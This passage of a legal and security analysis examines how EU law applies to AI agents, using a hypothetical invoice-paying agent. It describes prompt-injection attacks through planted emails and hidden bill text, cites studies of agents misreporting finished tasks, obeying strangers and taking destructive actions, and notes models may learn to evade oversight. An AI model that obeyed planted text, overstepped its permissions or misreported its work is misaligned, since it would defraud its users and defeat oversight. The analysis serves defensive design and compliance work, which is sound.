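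The manufacturer must also reduce the impact of an incident. The 5,000-euro limit restricts the loss from each invoice but not the total. An attacker who gets forty false invoices of 4,900 euros past the agent takes 196,000 euros without exceeding the limit. The vendor needs a cap on the daily total as well, and probably a delay before the first payment to any new supplier, so that somebody has time to cancel it.

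Finally, the product must record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data and functions. A useful log would link each payment to the email that prompted it, the action the model proposed and the check it passed. The customer must be able to opt out of logging, which is odd for a product that makes payments. The vendor could reasonably design the agent to stop automatic payments when the customer turns logging off.

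### How often planted instructions work

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent will follow them. Dziemian and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works through a public competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. About 3 per cent of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent.

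A success rate of 0.5 per cent still leaves a risk, because an attacker can send many emails at almost no expense. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one wording will probably resist close variants. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can try it on every company that uses the same agent. Newer models have also replaced those tested in the competition, so the invoice vendor should test its own agent rather than rely on these figures.

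In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) studied agents with real permissions in a live laboratory environment. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory, file storage and the ability to run commands, and twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with them, sometimes as attackers. The eleven resulting case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their own systems. The study was exploratory and gives no success rate, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the system's state showed it had not. This is a good reason for the surrounding program, rather than the model, to write the invoice agent's log.

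Other work classifies attacks without measuring how often they succeed. Nannini and colleagues suggest that standards writers could use the classifications in Kim and colleagues' systematic survey of attacks and defences, and in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The first three entries on OWASP's list are hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools, and abusing its identity and privileges. The ranking reflects expert judgement, so the vendor should not treat the ranks as probabilities.

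### Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability

The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent's tendency to obey planted text is almost certainly a vulnerability in this sense, even if a vendor objects that the model has no bug because it is meant to follow instructions in text. The definition does not require a bug, and "susceptibility" describes this tendency well.

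The invoice agent has a weakness of its own if it turns whatever the model produces into a payment without checking it. The vendor wrote that part of the agent and can change it. A better objection is that the weakness lies in another company's hosted model, which is probably not part of the product, but this is true only of the model's tendency to be fooled.

An *exploitable* vulnerability is one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". An attacker needs no special access to the invoice agent, because suppliers must be able to email it. If a planted email can make the agent pay a criminal's account, the vulnerability is exploitable. If the program pays only accounts that an employee has confirmed, the email may still fool the model, but the criminal gets nothing from it. Whether a weakness is exploitable therefore depends on the whole product, and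 the same model's weakness may be exploitable in one agent but not in another.

The vulnerability must also be *known* when the product goes on the market. In March 2026 the Commission took the view that a manufacturer can know of a vulnerability through public databases, prominent press reports, a researcher's private warning or its own tests. Prompt injection is widely known as a general problem, but that probably isn't enough by itself. Programs in certain languages are also widely known to be prone to memory errors, and people don't conclude from this that every such program has a known vulnerability. If the vendor's tests show that a particular kind of planted invoice leads to a wrong payment, however, the vendor knows of a vulnerability in its own product.

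This seems to reward vendors that don't test, but the reward is small because the Act separately requires a risk assessment before sale and regular security tests afterwards. A vendor that never tested its invoice-reading agent with a planted invoice would have trouble defending its assessment.

### Whether such an agent can lawfully be sold

On a strict reading, nobody would be allowed to sell an agent that reads strangers' messages and can do anything important once the requirements apply in December 2027. Products must come onto the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", and every vendor knows that planted text can mislead a model, but none can rule it out. The requirement has no qualifier, although legislators asked for "appropriate" control mechanisms and "appropriate" techniques for reducing the impact of incidents elsewhere in the same list, so they could have qualified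 this requirement too. A defender of this reading could add that product safety law often keeps a product off the market until someone can make it safe.

The risk-based reading relies on the list's introductory words, which make every requirement in it, including this one, apply "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". Article 13 likewise requires manufacturers to minimise risks, not to eliminate them. Orrick reports that the Commission's final guidance accepts that manufacturers cannot remove cybersecurity risk entirely, and allows a product on the market if they have sufficiently addressed the remaining risk. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), the Cybersecurity Coalition welcomes greater flexibility for manufacturers in managing vulnerabilities. Its account fits this reading, though the Coalition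 is not neutral, since it had asked for changes during the consultation.

The risk-based reading is better because it gives effect to the introductory words, which the strict reading ignores. The strict reading would also rule out much ordinary software, because developers often learn of a new flaw just before a release.

Even under this reading, according to Orrick, a manufacturer must measure the remaining risk against the level of security the Act requires. Its own appetite for risk, commercial strategy and the cost of a fix do not count. If the manufacturer cannot treat a risk adequately, it may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

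Selling a version of the invoice agent that takes the account number from the email and pays would probably breach the Act, because any stranger can attack it, one success costs up to 5,000 euros, and the vendor could remove most of the danger with a register of confirmed accounts. A warning in the manual would not cure the breach because, on the Commission's reading, instructions cannot make up for shortcomings in design. If the vendor adds the register and a daily cap, a planted email might still cause the agent to pay a genuine supplier too early, but that loss is small and usually recoverable. The vendor can therefore lawfully sell this version, even though its model is no harder to fool.

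A vendor that breaches the requirements in Annex I can be fined up to 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The requirements are harder to meet for general-purpose agents. An office agent that reads any mail, opens any website and writes to anyone has no short list of confirmed recipients for a program to check. Its vendor may have to require approval for every important action or sell the agent for a narrower purpose. Either restriction makes the agent less useful to customers who want it to work without interruption, but follows from combining wide permissions with a model that strangers can influence.

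### Why limits must be outside the model

Many agents' permissions are limited only by written instructions. The vendor writes "never pay an unknown account" in the standing instructions, which the model receives with every task. But the model also receives the supplier's email as text. Developers train models to give standing instructions more weight, yet a cleverly worded email sometimes overrides them. An access control has to enforce the same limits whatever anyone writes to the agent. A written instruction cannot do that, so it should not count as an access control. It is still worth including because it prevents many mistakes when nobody is attacking the agent.

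One way to enforce a limit is to have the model propose each payment in a fixed format that contains only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. An ordinary program then looks up the supplier's confirmed account and checks the amount against the limits per invoice and per day. If the payment passes, the program makes it with the bank key, which the model cannot access. Otherwise, the program rejects the payment or refers it to an employee. A planted email could change the model's proposal without changing these checks.

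Some vendors add a second model that screens incoming mail for suspicious instructions. This can stop some attacks, but attackers can fool the second model too, so it shouldn't be the only protection.

The check must also be somewhere the agent cannot change it. If the agent can run commands on the computer that stores its payment limit, it may be able to edit the limit. Often the best place for a limit is the system that receives the agent's requests. If a bank caps payments made with a particular key at 20,000 euros a day, the cap holds even if an attacker takes over the whole agent.

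Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the AI Act. They list "privilege minimization outside the generative model" among the compliance problems specific to agents, and argue that any standard on the cybersecurity of tool-using systems must deal with privileges in the system's architecture. The Cyber Resilience Act does not say that limits must be outside the model. But it is hard to see how a vendor could show protection against unauthorised access with a control that an unauthorised person might be able to override by prompting the model.

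#### A mail agent with read-only access

Suppose a company wants an agent that reads supplier mail every morning and writes a summary for the accounts department. The agent never needs to send, move or delete anything.

The quick way to build an email-reading agent is to give it the mailbox password and instruct the model only to read emails. The agent then has all the mailbox owner's permissions. If an attacker sends an email instructing it to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, only the model's refusal would prevent this, because the mail server will accept the request as genuine.

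The safer way is to request a read-only key from the mail server. The same email may still fool the model, but the server will reject any attempt to send the message. The vendor could also restrict the key to the invoice folder, which would support data minimisation. If the mail service offers no read-only key, the vendor can put a small program between the agent and the mailbox that holds a full-access key and forwards only read requests. This is weaker, since an attacker who breaks into that program gets full access to the mailbox, but the model still cannot send mail.

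The agent can still do harm with read-only access to email. A planted email can distort the agent's summary, and an employee may act on that summary. The agent could also leak what it has read if it has another way to communicate, such as opening web addresses. The vendor therefore has to assess the agent's permissions together, because permissions that each seem modest may let information out when combined.

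### The rule of 2

Spain's data protection authority has adopted a simple test for such combinations. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guidance that the authority published in February, sets out a "rule of 2". It began in 2021 as a rule for browser security, and several authors, including Meta, later adapted it to agents. It concerns three features of an agent:

1. It processes information that nobody has checked and that may contain an attack.
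2. It has access to sensitive information.
3. It acts automatically, without human supervision.

An agent may have any two of these features but not all three. The authority gives the example of an agent that answers email automatically. If the agent accepts mail from anyone, can read sensitive information without restriction and sends replies by itself, the authority considers that the organisation should not allow that configuration. Besides sending a reply, the actions that count include changing the agent's long-term memory and copying sensitive information to another place within the organisation.

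The invoice agent has all three features. Anyone can send it mail, it can see the company's accounts and bank details, and it pays without approval. It has to lose one of them to comply with the rule.

| Feature given up | The invoice agent after the change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked information | Accepts bills only from suppliers that log in to a portal | A criminal may control a supplier's login, and small suppliers may keep sending email |
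| Sensitive information | Works without access to accounts, bank details or personal data | It can no longer do its job |
| Automatic action | An employee approves every payment and every entry in the accounts | It saves much less time, and an employee who approves hundreds of payments may stop reading them |

The last row includes entries in the accounts because the authority's wording covers any automatic action with an effect inside or outside the organisation. Many vendors would assume that only the payments need approval.

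The vendor can avoid most of these drawbacks by dividing the agent in two. One part uses the model to read incoming mail, has no permission to act, and passes on only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. The other part is an ordinary program that checks these against purchase orders and confirmed accounts before paying. Neither part has all three features, provided that the second verifies what it receives. An attacker can still falsify an amount, but cannot put an instruction into a field that accepts only numbers. The authority does not discuss this design, and someone could argue that the product as a whole still has all three features. However, the design achieves the rule's purpose, which is to keep a stranger's text from directing a powerful action.

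The rule is a crude measure of risk because it doesn't distinguish an agent that can spend five euros from one that can spend five million, or account for whether anyone can undo the action. An agent with only two of the features can also do serious harm. For example, one that reads unchecked web pages and acts on them could delete a company's public website without access to sensitive information. The AEPD calls the rule a minimum and a good starting point, and says data protection law requires more, such as accurate input and limits on the personal data the agent can reach.

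Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, a law firm's summary, suggests that businesses may treat the guidance's safeguards as a compliance checklist. Besides the rule of 2, they include a list of permitted tools, filters between the stages of an agent's reasoning, and hard limits on how many steps it can take. These safeguards match the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements quite closely. For instance, a list of permitted tools reduces the attack surface, and a limit on steps reduces the impact of an incident.

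The guidance is about data protection, so it mainly concerns organisations that use agents to process personal data. Following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act. It still matters to the invoice vendor, because the vendor's Spanish customers answer to the AEPD and are likely to ask which of the three features the agent lacks.

### Harm without an attacker

Suppose a supplier sends a reminder for an unpaid bill of 4,000 euros, and the invoice agent pays it. The agent then finds the original bill in another folder and pays that too. The company has paid twice even though every security measure worked as intended. The account is on the register, both payments are under the limit, and the log is complete.

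An agent's mistake, such as misunderstanding a reminder, could count as a cyber threat, because the EU's definition includes any event that could harm a system's users. That is not enough to bring the mistake under the Act. A vulnerability must be something that a threat can exploit, and the mistake exploits nothing, because the definition of an exploitable vulnerability refers to an adversary.

The boundary is less clear when an honest email exposes a security weakness. Suppose a supplier writes "please ignore our earlier bank details and use these", and the agent obeys. Nobody has attacked the company, but the agent has a vulnerability that the vendor must fix, because a criminal could have sent the same sentence.

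Some security measures, such as a daily cap on payments, also limit the damage from ordinary mistakes. But the Act does not require the vendor to add a measure that only prevents mistakes, such as comparing each new bill with those already paid. It also sets no minimum accuracy, so an agent that is secure against hijacking may still make many bookkeeping errors.

### What the AI Act adds for high-risk agents

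Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act partly fill this gap, but only for high-risk systems such as the recruitment agent.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. The system must also cope as well as possible with errors and inconsistencies, including those arising from its contact with people and other systems. These duties apply whether or not anyone attacks the system. If the recruitment agent regularly misreads foreign qualifications, its provider may be in breach of Article 15 even if the agent is secure.

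The article's cybersecurity rules also fit prompt injection more closely than the Cyber Resilience Act does, because they cover attempts by outsiders to change a system's use, output or performance. The provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate", so this requirement can also be read as risk-based.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to trust machines too readily. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

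A stop button is of little use if the recruitment agent can send 300 rejections in the minute before anyone looks. The provider could hold rejections for a day, show the overseer the reasons for each score, and let the overseer change the result before the applicant hears anything. A person does not have to approve every step, though. The agent could schedule interviews immediately, because they are easier to reverse.

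Nannini and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to evade oversight because reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks. If so, the provider should not let the model decide when to ask for approval. The program that holds back the rejections should be separate from the model, for the same reason that the program holding the bank key should be.

A company that buys the recruitment agent will therefore learn how accurate it is and have a way to overrule it. The AI Act does not require the invoice agent's vendor to provide either, so the vendor could sell the agent without measuring how often it pays the same bill twice.

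## Documenting what an agent is allowed to do

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires the vendor of the invoice agent to document the agent's design, risks and tests. Neither that act nor the AI Act's documentation rules for high-risk systems explicitly require a list of the agent's permissions, but such a list would still be the easiest way to meet several requirements in both laws. A vendor can write it as an authority record (no law uses this term), which lists each thing an agent may do, what enforces the limit and who can withdraw the permission.

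### What the documents must contain

The main document under the Cyber Resilience Act is the technical file. Under Article 31, it must contain "all relevant data or details" of how the manufacturer meets the security requirements. Annex VII sets the minimum content, which includes the product's intended purpose, its architecture, the risk assessment, the standards the manufacturer applied or the solutions it used instead, and test reports. The manufacturer must complete the file before the product goes on the market and keep it for ten years or the support period, whichever is longer.

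Article 31 arguably covers the limits a vendor places on an agent's permissions, but it can miss permissions that have no limit. If the vendor relies on a daily payment cap to reduce the impact of an incident, the cap is a means of compliance and belongs in the file. A permission without any limit is not a means of compliance, so a file could describe every safeguard and still leave out the most dangerous permission.

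The risk assessment should identify that permission, but it may not. Article 13 requires the manufacturer to analyse the risks that follow from the product's purpose, foreseeable use and conditions of use, including "the assets to be protected". The Act treats a cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size and likelihood of a loss, and the vendor cannot estimate the loss without knowing how much the agent can pay and how often. But the vendor could make that estimate for payments without mentioning that the agent's mailbox key also allows it to delete mail.

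The vendor shows the technical file to authorities on request. Customers normally get only the information listed in Annex II, which covers the product's purpose and security properties, foreseeable circumstances that may create significant security risks, and instructions for setting the product up and decommissioning it securely. A customer could learn from this that the agent pays invoices, but not necessarily which keys it holds.

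For high-risk systems such as the recruitment agent, the provider also needs the AI Act's technical documentation. One heading in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, an online copy of the required contents, comes close to a list of permissions. It covers how the system interacts with hardware or software outside itself. Other headings cover human oversight and signed, dated test reports. The security heading reads only "cybersecurity measures put in place". If a high-risk system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, its maker writes a single set of technical documentation for both laws.

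Small companies may use a simplified form under either law. The AI Act, as amended in July 2026, also allows this for small mid-cap companies, which are somewhat larger (European Commission, *Article 11*). The simplified form leaves less room for detail, but an authority record for a simple agent fits on two pages.

A manufacturer that breaches Article 31 of the Cyber Resilience Act risks a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, the fine is up to 5 million euros or 1 per cent of turnover. A claimant may also use the manufacturer's documentation in court after an agent causes damage.

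### The fields of an authority record

A useful record needs nine fields for each permission. The table matches them to existing requirements, but this is an interpretation because the requirements do not mention agents.

| Field | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act's Annex IV, if the agent is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Data minimisation; intended purpose | Interaction with other software, 1(b) |
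| System reached | Limited attack surface; architecture | Interaction with other software, 1(b) |
| Credential and its lifetime | Protection from unauthorised access | Cybersecurity measures, 2(h) |
| Spending or volume limit | Reduced impact of incidents; risk assessment | Risk management, 5 |
| What enforces the limit | Protection from unauthorised access; integrity of commands | Architecture, 2(c) |
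| When a person must approve | Secure default configuration | Human oversight, 2(e) |
| What the log records | Recording and monitoring of activity | Monitoring and control, 3 |
| How to revoke the permission | Reset to the original state; secure decommissioning | Human oversight, 2(e) |
| Test that the limit holds | Test reports; regular security tests | Test reports, 2(g) |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers revocation least well. It requires a way to reset the whole product and instructions for taking it out of service. But a company that suspects fraud may want to stop an agent's payments within a minute while letting it go on reading mail, and the Act does not expressly require vendors to make that possible. It also does not require a person to approve any of the agent's actions, although a vendor may need an approval step to make its default settings secure.

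### A record for the invoice agent

Suppose the vendor gives the agent six permissions. The first table covers what each permission allows and what limits it.

| No. | Action | System reached | Credential and lifetime | Limit | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read bills | Invoice mailbox | Read-only key, one hour | Reading only; 500 messages a day | Mail server; the vendor's mail program counts messages |
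| 2 | Send a bill's text to the model | Model company's service | Key held in the vendor's cloud service, 90 days | 20 pages per bill | Filter in the cloud service |
| 3 | Write draft entries | Accounting program | Account that can only create drafts, 24 hours | 300 drafts a day | Accounting program |
| 4 | Create a missing purchase order | Accounting program | Account that can only create orders, 24 hours | 5,000 euros per order | Accounting program |
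| 5 | Pay a bill | Bank's payment service | Payment key that the model cannot reach, 30 days | 5,000 euros per bill; 20,000 euros a day | Payment program, using purchase orders and the supplier register; the bank enforces the daily total |
| 6 | Send a supplier a query | Mail server | Send-only key, one hour | 50 messages a day, from fixed templates, to registered addresses | The vendor's sending program |

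The second table covers how people control and check the same permissions.

| No. | When a person must approve | What the log records | How to revoke | Test that the limit holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Each message read, with the time | Cancel the key at the mail server | Try to send and delete mail with the key; both attempts fail |
| 2 | Never | Bill, pages sent, model version | Disable the key in the cloud service | Submit a 21-page bill; the filter stops it |
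| 3 | Before a draft becomes final | Draft and source email | Disable the account | Try to change a final entry; the attempt fails |
| 4 | Never | Order and the bill behind it | Disable the account | Try to create an order for 5,001 euros; the attempt fails |
| 5 | Before the first payment to any supplier | Bill, order, amount and result of each check | Cancel the key at the bank | Submit five valid bills of 4,900 euros in a day; the fifth payment fails |
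| 6 | Never | Recipient and text | Cancel the key at the mail server | Request a message to an unregistered address; the program refuses |

Employees pay any bill over 5,000 euros themselves.

A key's lifetime matters mainly if somebody steals the key. A thief who copies the mailbox key can use it for at most an hour. But if the agent's software requests a new key every hour, the short lifetime gives little protection against an attacker who controls the agent. The record should therefore also include what renews each key.

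Revocation can also take time. Some systems check a key's expiry date but not whether it has been cancelled, so a cancelled one-hour key may keep working until the hour ends. This is probably acceptable for the mailbox, but it would not be for the 30-day payment key, so the vendor should confirm that the bank rejects a cancelled key at once.

The vendor can only record the permissions that the product offers and their default values. If a customer lowers the payment limit to 500 euros or connects another tool, the vendor's file will not show it. The customer therefore needs its own copy of the record with the values it chose, and the vendor could supply a blank template with the Annex II information. Publishing the exact limits is riskier, because a criminal who knows of the 5,000-euro limit could send fraudulent bills for 4,900 euros.

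### Two permissions that combine into a fraud

The agent can stay within every limit in this record and still pay for work that nobody did, because it can both create purchase orders (row 4) and pay bills (row 5).

The vendor had a sensible reason for letting the agent create a missing purchase order from a bill (row 4). Employees often order small things by phone and forget to enter a purchase order, so the payment program rejects the genuine bill because there is no order to match it to.

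Suppose a technician who once repaired the company's printers sends a bill for 4,800 euros for a repair that never happened. Hidden text in the bill states that the manager has agreed to the work, and the agent creates an order for 4,800 euros. The payment program pays because the supplier is registered, the order matches the bill and the amount is below the limit. The technician can do this four times in a day, collecting 19,200 euros, before the bank's cap stops the next payment. The approval rule doesn't stop these payments either, because an employee approved the technician's first payment years ago. The hidden text may even be unnecessary, since row 4 covers creating orders for bills that lack them.

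Neither permission could cause this loss alone. The false order would move no money without row 5, and the payment program would block the payment without row 4 because it would find no order. A vendor that tests each row separately will therefore approve both.

The check in row 5 relies on purchase orders and the supplier register, but row 4 lets the agent write purchase orders. The agent can therefore supply evidence meant to restrain it. Readers can see this problem because the enforcement field names the information that each check uses. They could not have seen it from the record if the vendor had written only "payment program" in row 5.

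To look for such problems, the vendor can list what each check relies on, list what the agent can write, and investigate any overlap. Six permissions make 15 pairs to compare. An office agent with 40 tools has 780, which is tedious by hand but easy for a program. The method also finds longer chains if the vendor follows the links from one row to the next. It misses chains that run through a person, such as when the agent writes a misleading draft and an employee relies on it to confirm a false order.

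The fix is to make the payment program ignore any order that an employee has not created or approved. Accountants apply the same rule to people and call it "separation of duties", meaning that whoever orders goods should not also pay for them. Some genuine bills will then wait for an employee again, so the vendor loses part of the convenience it wanted.

This type of failure is well known in agent security. Nannini and colleagues report that a survey by Kim and colleagues describes agents causing harm using only permissions they legitimately hold, and that current defences do not prevent it.

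### Published proposals for recording authority

The closest thing to an authority record is the inventory of actions, data, systems and affected people that Nannini and colleagues recommend. The provider checks whether each of the agent's tools processes personal data, interacts with a connected product, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. The invoice agent's mail tool processes personal data, so data protection law applies.

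The inventory helps a provider find the laws that apply, so it leaves out payment limits, tests and how long keys last. Nannini and colleagues call for some related controls elsewhere, such as authorising each action separately and giving the agent keys only for the action it is about to take. Their inventory also lists the people affected, which the invoice agent's record does not. The vendor of the recruitment agent should add that field, because a wrongly sent rejection may deprive an applicant of a job without any loss to the company.

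They also object to fixed approval rules, arguing that requiring approval for every financial action treats a small routine payment like a large one close to a sanctions-screening threshold. They would have the system decide case by case, using signals such as the model's confidence. This could spare employees many pointless approvals, but it is much harder to document and test. An assessor can check a 5,000-euro threshold with two payments but might need hundreds to check a rule based on confidence. For the invoice agent, a fixed threshold is the better minimum, and the vendor could use the other signals to require additional approvals.

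Agent identifiers record which agent is making a request. They matter to outsiders such as a supplier whose website the invoice agent visits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that only seven publish stable identification strings and network addresses that a website can check. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. One product, ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests cryptographically so that a site can verify their origin, but the signature does not show whether the customer allowed the agent to make the request.

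Authenticated delegation adds this information. The customer issues the agent a signed credential that specifies whom it acts for, what it may do and until when, and the receiving system checks the credential before acting on the agent's request. Machines can then enforce part of the authority record. If the bank accepted such credentials, the customer could write the 20,000-euro cap into one. However, each receiving system normally receives only the credential meant for it. The bank would not know that the same agent can also create purchase orders, so it could not detect the technician's fraud.

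A software bill of materials is the only one of these documents that the Cyber Resilience Act requires. It is a machine-readable list of a product's software components, and it must include at least those the product uses directly. Some formats, such as CycloneDX, can also list AI models, and a vendor could add the agent's tools. A vendor that learns of a flaw in a mail connector could then find every product that contains the connector. But the list would not show whether the connector's key can only read the mailbox or can also delete all of it. The Act's definition also covers only components included in the product's software, so the vendor probably does not have to list a model hosted by another company.

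The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on agent identity in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments on identifying and authorising agents, auditing them so that no one can later deny an action, and limiting prompt injection. These topics correspond to the record's fields on credentials, enforcement and logs.

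According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference programme, NIST received more than 600 formal responses, and the demonstration was still being planned. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* reports that the agency has since released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously. The work may eventually give vendors a common way to describe an agent's credentials. It will not create a presumption of conformity with EU law, and an identity standard alone would not show vendors which permissions are dangerous in combination.

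### What makers disclose now

The AI Agent Index is the best public evidence of how much makers disclose about their agents' permissions and limits. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, 1,350 in total, in public sources and correspondence with the makers. They found nothing for 227 of these. Safety information was missing much more often, with 135 of 240 entries empty. The data describes the products as of 31 December 2025, according to the index's *Further Details*. No newer edition appears to have come out, and some makers may disclose more by now.

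Several of the Index's categories resemble fields of an authority record:

| Field | What Staufer and colleagues found among 30 agents |
|---|---|
| What enforces the limit | Nine document a sandbox or virtual machine that isolates the agent; nine document no guardrails at all |
| When a person must approve | Three command-line tools ask before sensitive operations such as editing files; four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as payments |
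| What the log records | Ten show detailed traces of actions; twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit |
| How to stop the agent | Twenty document a way to pause or stop it; four that run autonomously document none |
| Tests | Twenty-five disclose no internal safety results; three have documented testing by outsiders |

A customer who can stop an agent may still be unable to revoke a single permission. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A company that wanted to suspend payments would lose its mail processing too.

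The Index has no category for how long credentials last or for spending limits, so even a complete entry might not let a buyer work out how much money the agent could lose in a day. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety categories, and its entry is a good example of disclosure. The tool can only read by default, asks before it edits files or runs commands, and can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders.

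These figures measure what companies disclose, not how safe their agents are. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and a maker with an empty entry may have excellent controls that it keeps private. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index leaves out agents built for a single field, such as the invoice agent. Small vendors may also disclose more or less than the large ones it covers.

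Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting is not enough and that structured requirements may be needed. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of installed agents to keep a technical file, but they won't have to publish it, so a future Index could find just as many gaps.

The European Commission could require an authority record without a new law. Article 31(5) of the Cyber Resilience Act lets it add elements to the technical file to reflect technological developments, and Article 11 of the AI Act gives it a similar power over Annex IV. The Commission could reasonably use both powers to require a short list of permissions for software that acts without approval. The list would help authorities investigate an agent, but customers would still depend on what the vendor chose to show them.

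### Telling a sound record from a paper exercise

The vendor of the invoice agent assesses its own product, so it could quickly fill in the record from memory, and no outsider may ever read it. An agent browser will probably need a notified body, so it is more likely to be scrutinised. If the maker has not applied harmonised standards, a notified body examining the product's design must test whether the maker's own solutions meet the requirements.

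An assessor should check the systems that the agent can reach before reading the record. The mail server, the accounting program and the bank can each show which keys they have issued to the agent and what those keys allow. The record is incomplete if the bank shows a second payment key, and wrong if the mail server shows full access where row 1 lists a read-only key. An assessor who reads the record first will tend to look only for what it lists, which makes such errors harder to find.

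The assessor should then use a key without going through the agent. If the key from row 1 can delete a message, only the agent's instructions prevented deletion, and an attacker may be able to override them. This test is especially useful for catching careless vendors, who tend to describe what the agent normally does instead of what its keys permit.

The assessor can check revocation by cancelling the payment key during a series of test payments and timing how long it takes until one fails. The assessor can also ask the employee who would have to cancel the key at night whether they know how.

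To check the log, the assessor should look in it for each payment on the bank statement. An assessor who started from the log would miss any payment that the agent made without logging it. Nannini and colleagues likewise argue that an audit must independently verify the state of the connected systems, because agents sometimes misreport what they did.

How much weight test results deserve depends on what enforces the limit. If an ordinary program compares an amount with 5,000, a handful of tests around that figure is fairly convincing, because the program will treat the same input the same way each time. If a model decides whether a bill looks suspicious, 50 correct decisions out of 50 are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. That figure also assumes that future bills resemble the test bills, but an attacker will try to submit bills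 that differ from them.

An assessor should also be suspicious of a record in which every test passed the first time. Vendors that really test the limits on an agent usually find at least one that does not hold, and a sound record includes the failed test, the repair and the retest.

### Why a record of permissions does not predict behaviour

Suppose the vendor replaces the invoice agent's model with a cheaper one that misreads one amount in fifty. The agent's permissions, keys and limits stay the same, and it still passes every test in the record, but the company's accounts will contain more errors. Two agents with identical authority records can therefore differ greatly in how well they do their work.

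Testing every possible course of action is not a practical solution, because there are too many. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with k tools can combine them in up to kⁿ ways over n steps. The invoice agent's six actions allow 7,776 sequences of five steps, and an office agent's 40 tools allow more than 100 million. The same email may also lead to different actions on different days, since a model's output can vary for the same input.

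The company can instead use the record to calculate an upper limit on some losses. The invoice agent can pay out at most 20,000 euros a day. If an employee compares its payments with genuine orders every Friday, the agent can lose at most 100,000 euros over five banking days before anyone can notice. This calculation assumes only that the bank enforces the cap, and doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Halving the cap would halve the figure, and checking every day would reduce it to 20,000 euros.

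Permissions that do not involve money have no such natural limit. The record shows that the agent can write 300 draft entries a day, but not what happens if a manager relies on a wrong one when deciding whether the company can afford to hire someone. To estimate that risk, the vendor would have to run the agent on a large sample of old bills and count its mistakes, which the Cyber Resilience Act does not require.

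## Updates, changing behaviour and incident reports after release

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act gives the vendor of the invoice agent duties that last for years after the sale. The vendor must usually fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, report attacks within a day of becoming aware of them, and assess the agent again if an update makes it riskier or changes its purpose. These duties suit a program that changes only when its maker releases an update. The Act deals less well with changes that occur because another company replaces the agent's model or because the agent retains information from past tasks.

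### When a change makes the agent a new product

A substantial modification can require a new assessment. The Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act and the Commission's Blue Guide (a non-binding handbook on EU product rules) each have their own test for what counts as one.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change of any size is a "substantial modification" if it affects the product's security compliance or purpose. Recital 39 adds that a software update is a substantial modification if it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

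The AI Act's test is similar, but it covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not require a new assessment.

Under the Blue Guide, a change to a product is substantial only if it meets three conditions. It must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee; it must change the hazard or increase the risk; and someone must supply the changed product. OSADL, an association for open-source software in industry, refers manufacturers to the Blue Guide when they apply the Cyber Resilience Act. This usually works because recital 39 of the Act uses much of the same language. But the recital puts "or" between a new purpose and a higher risk, so an update that only raises the risk can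 be substantial under the Act without meeting the Blue Guide's first condition. The Act prevails where the two differ because the guide cannot change the law.

The table applies the three tests to five changes. The invoice agent is not high-risk, so the AI Act column shows what would happen if it were.

| Change | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, if the agent were high-risk | Blue Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
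| Security patch | No, if it only reduces risk | No, unless it makes the agent less accurate or affects another requirement | No, it is maintenance |
| New model version | Depends on test results | Depends on test results and on what the provider planned | Depends on test results |
| New tool | Usually yes | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance | Usually yes |
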